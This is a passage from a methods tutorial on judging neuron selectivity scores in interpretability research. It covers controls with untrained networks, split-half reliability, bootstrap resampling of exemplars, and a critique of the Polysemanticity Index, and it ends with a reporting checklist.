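These controls tested neuron matching, but researchers can also use them to test a selectivity score. When the control is an untrained network and the score is based on firings, researchers should compare units with similar numbers of firings, because random weights can change how often units fire, and sparse firing alone lowers entropy.

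Comparing a neuron with those in an untrained network won't expose every shortcut. Training could strengthen the neuron's response to snow without making it respond to skis. If it were labeled "skis", it would then differ from its untrained counterparts even though the label was wrong.

### Splitting the data and shrinking it

Split-half reliability measures how much a ranking of neurons depends on which exemplars were used. The researcher randomly divides each concept's exemplars into two halves, scores every neuron on both, and correlates the two sets of scores. Photographs of the same dog should stay in the same half. Averaging the correlation over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

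If r is the correlation between halves, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full dataset as

2r / (1 + r).

A value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly noise. A high value is harder to interpret because it can come entirely from the gap between two groups of neurons. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 neurons in the invented layer are perfect detectors and the other 950 are diffuse. Each half has four exemplars per concept, so the researcher uses a list of four. The correlation between halves would be about 0.78, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.88. But the correlation among the 950 diffuse neurons is zero, so their order is meaningless. The researcher should calculate reliability separately for the neurons whose ranking matters.

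Differences in firing rate can also produce high reliability. Suppose every unit in a layer fires at random, half of them on 5 per cent of inputs and half on 50 per cent. If the researcher computes the entropy of each unit's firings separately on each half of the dataset, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.84, because the sparser units have lower entropy in both halves. Yet no unit responds to any concept.

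A curve of score against n helps to reveal errors that both halves share. The researcher repeats the analysis with two exemplars per concept, then four, then eight, and checks whether the scores have settled. With k set equal to n, the invented dataset gives these averages:

| Exemplars per concept (n) | Perfect detector | Diffuse neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.88 |

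At n = 8, the diffuse neuron's score is 1.88 and still rising, far below its true entropy of 3.00. From that score, a researcher might infer that the neuron responds equally to six or seven concepts, but it responds equally to all 20.

Dravid and colleagues drew a similar curve for their matches, using between 1,000 and 100 million tokens of text and between 1 and 50,000 generated images. At each size, they measured how many of the Rosetta Neurons they had also found at the previous size. By 50,000 images, the number of matches had levelled off and the sets from successive sizes overlapped almost completely. The set for text also became more stable as the sample grew, and they chose 10 million tokens to balance stability against the computation required.

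A curve that has levelled off as the dataset grows can still depend on the type of data. Dravid and colleagues repeated the matching for two image models with real photographs instead of generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated images produced about 93 per cent as many matches as the photographs, and the two sets of matches had a Jaccard index of roughly 0.8. About 14 per cent of the matches found with photographs were therefore missing with generated images.

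### Resampling the exemplars

A bootstrap shows how much a result could change with a different sample, without collecting one. Yan and colleagues use it to find out whether a neuron keeps the same label:

1. Draw a new dataset from the probing dataset at random with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The new dataset has the same number of inputs as the original.
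2. Find the concept that best matches the neuron on the new dataset.
3. Repeat this K times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a list until together they account for a chosen share of the wins, such as 95 out of 100.

A long list means that the data aren't enough to determine a single label. Yan and colleagues tested two labelling methods on neurons in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with K = 100. Network Dissection compares the regions where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match a neuron's responses to words. The most frequent concept won 79.2 per cent of the time on average with Network Dissection and 66.9 per cent with CLIP-Dissect. On average, it took 2.08 concepts to cover 90 per cent of the wins with Network Dissection and 3.11 with CLIP-Dissect.

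Neither Network Dissection nor CLIP-Dissect was always more stable. On ConvNeXt-Base, another image model, the most frequent concept was chosen only 27.8 per cent of the time with Network Dissection, compared with 53.7 per cent with CLIP-Dissect. Because the researchers could reuse the recorded activations, 100 resamples added only about 30 per cent to CLIP-Dissect's running time on the same model.

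Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the list contains the best concept. Their proof treats the resamples as independent, as if each were a newly collected dataset, but they all come from the same inputs. If the wrong concept wins on the original dataset by luck, it will probably win on most of the resamples too.

Even without this problem, the guarantee would be useless for the invented dataset. It depends on the gap in true similarity between the best concept and the runner-up. With recall as the similarity score, 20 concepts and eight exemplars of each, the guarantee still allows an error rate of 73 per cent in a single trial, even if the gap is 1, the largest possible. With a gap of 0.5, lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 67 exemplars per concept.

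Resampling also distorts entropy when exemplars are scarce. If a researcher draws eight photographs with replacement from a set of eight dog photographs, the new sample contains 5.3 different photographs on average. Copies of the same photograph have identical activations, so they sit next to each other in a top-k list and make the list look less varied. In the invented dataset, a diffuse neuron's top-8 entropy falls from an average of 1.88 to about 1.45. An interval based on these resamples would be too low.

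Resampling all 160 photographs together has the opposite effect on the perfect dog detector's score. About 45 per cent of resamples contain fewer than eight dogs, so photographs of other concepts enter the list and raise the score above 0. Resampling within each concept keeps the number of dogs fixed but still duplicates photographs. Drawing half of the exemplars without replacement avoids duplicates, and the researcher can compare the resulting scores with those from other samples of the same size.

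### Changing the settings and predicting new activations

Most scores depend on choices such as the length of the list, the activation threshold and the number of clusters. The researcher should repeat the analysis across the range of settings a reasonable colleague might have chosen. If the main conclusion changes within that range, the score can't support it.

A difference between groups of neurons may remain stable even when the individual scores change with dataset size. Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a model that can read images, classify whether each neuron responds to a single visual feature, using between 2 and 50 of the neuron's top images. With more images, GPT-5.4 classified fewer neurons as having one meaning, but the gap between Rosetta Neurons and other neurons remained stable. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the groups differ than that any particular percentage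 of neurons have a single meaning.

Kopf and colleagues found a different trade-off in the number of clusters. Adding clusters improved each neuron's best description but worsened its average one, because the extra clusters split coherent patterns. Anyone who reports only the best description would conclude that more clusters are always better.

Predicting activations on new inputs is a more demanding check. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a neuron's 20 most activating images, with maps of where the neuron was active. They then showed it ten more images in random order, five of them the neuron's next most activating and five from the less activating half of the dataset, and asked it to pick out the activating ones. Over five sets of 100 neurons, its accuracy was 79.2 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing.

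The average is well above chance, but ten images provide little evidence about an individual neuron. Someone who guessed on each image would get at least eight of the ten right 5.5 per cent of the time. The test also can't establish that a neuron has only one meaning. If the top 20 images show dogs and bread, the model can learn to choose both. The test images come from the top and the lower half of the ranking, so the test leaves out the moderate activations where a weaker second meaning might appear.

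### The Polysemanticity Index

The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) combines several of these checks. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* applies it to channels in ResNet-50, using photographs from Tiny ImageNet. For each channel, it collects the 50 image patches with the highest activations, has CLIP turn each patch into a vector, and sorts the vectors into two to five clusters. It then calculates three components:

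- **Separation (S)** measures how compact the clusters are and how far apart they lie.
- **Label alignment (Q)** measures how well the clusters correspond to the photographs' class labels, using normalised mutual information.
- **Distinctness (D)** measures how much better each cluster matches its closest text description than its second closest.

Each component has its own null distribution. The paper subtracts the null's average from the raw score, divides by the null's standard deviation, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the chance level. PSI is the product of the three values, so its chance level is 0.5³, or 0.125.

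The table shows how well each score separated real channels from null data. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Layer 4 is the later of the two layers.

| Score | Null | AUROC, layer 3 | AUROC, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Rotate all the vectors together | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Q | Shuffle the cluster assignments | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| D | Use unrelated text, or shuffle the text | 0.820 | 0.874 |
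| PSI | All three | 0.940 | 0.987 |

The paper's text gives an AUROC of 0.599 for PSI in layer 4, but its introduction gives about 0.99, which agrees with the table. Even the higher figure shows only that real channels differ from random data, which would also be true of a channel that responds only to dogs.

The null for S can't test whether the clusters are real, because it rotates all the vectors together. This doesn't change the distances between them, so any clusters remain exactly as compact and separate as before. The reported AUROC of 1.000 is therefore hard to explain, unless the calculation differed from the description.

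D doesn't measure whether the clusters have different meanings. Two clusters could both match "dog" clearly and produce a high score. D could also be too low, because the text descriptions include six phrasings of each of 267 concepts. Unless the method combines the phrasings first, a cluster's two closest descriptions may be phrasings of the same concept.

The rankings also depend heavily on the settings. Using the top 40 patches instead of the top 50 gave a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the original ranking. With ten patches, the correlation was 0.21. Changing the model that encodes the text descriptions gave a correlation of about 0.21 for D across 200 neurons. Each null used only 20 random draws, which also adds noise to every component.

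PSI was higher in layer 4 than in layer 3, and the paper concludes that polysemanticity increases with depth. But patches for later layers cover more of the photograph, so PSI may be higher only because CLIP can name those patches more easily.

An intervention on ten high-scoring neurons provides some independent evidence. Replacing a neuron's most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised its activation by an average of 0.15, while using a patch from its other cluster lowered it. This suggests that the clusters capture a difference that affects the neuron's activation. It is weaker evidence that these neurons have two meanings, because a neuron with two preferred features should respond strongly to both.

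### The verdict on 20 concepts with eight exemplars each

Planting ruled out the list of 20 for the invented dataset, so the verdict applies to top-8 entropy.

| Claim about a neuron | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It is related to the labelled concepts | Supported if it scores 0.97 or lower, subject to the untrained control |
| One concept dominates its strongest responses | Supported if it scores 0, subject to a check on new photographs |
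| It responds to one concept and nothing else | Not interpretable at this size |
| It responds to about six concepts, because it scores 1.8 | Not interpretable at this size |
| It is more selective than another neuron, because it scores 1.7 and the other scores 1.9 | Not interpretable at this size |

Changing the score would not show that a neuron responds to only one concept. A neuron that doesn't fire on any of eight bread photographs could still fire on up to 31 per cent of bread photographs in general. The researcher could publish the neurons that score 0 as candidates, then collect more examples of the other concepts they are most likely to respond to.

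### What to report

A paper that uses one of these scores should give readers enough information to reach their own verdict:

- the number of concepts, the exemplars of each, and how many separate documents, people or objects they come from
- the exact formula and settings, including the unit of entropy, the list length, the rule for ties and any filters
- the number of firings behind each score, if the score uses firings
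- the scores of planted neurons, shown next to those of real neurons
- how the researchers shuffled the labels, how many times they did so, and how many neurons and concepts they searched
- how often untrained neurons pass the same cut-off
- the reliability of the scores among the neurons that the paper discusses
- every setting tried, including those that changed the result
- a verdict on each claim, with "not interpretable at this size" as one of the options.

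A paper shouldn't count a neuron as diffuse or polysemantic when its score is "not interpretable at this size", because that verdict describes the dataset and the score. Omitting these neurons without comment would also be misleading, because the remaining neurons would no longer represent the layer. The paper should report separately how many neurons received this verdict.
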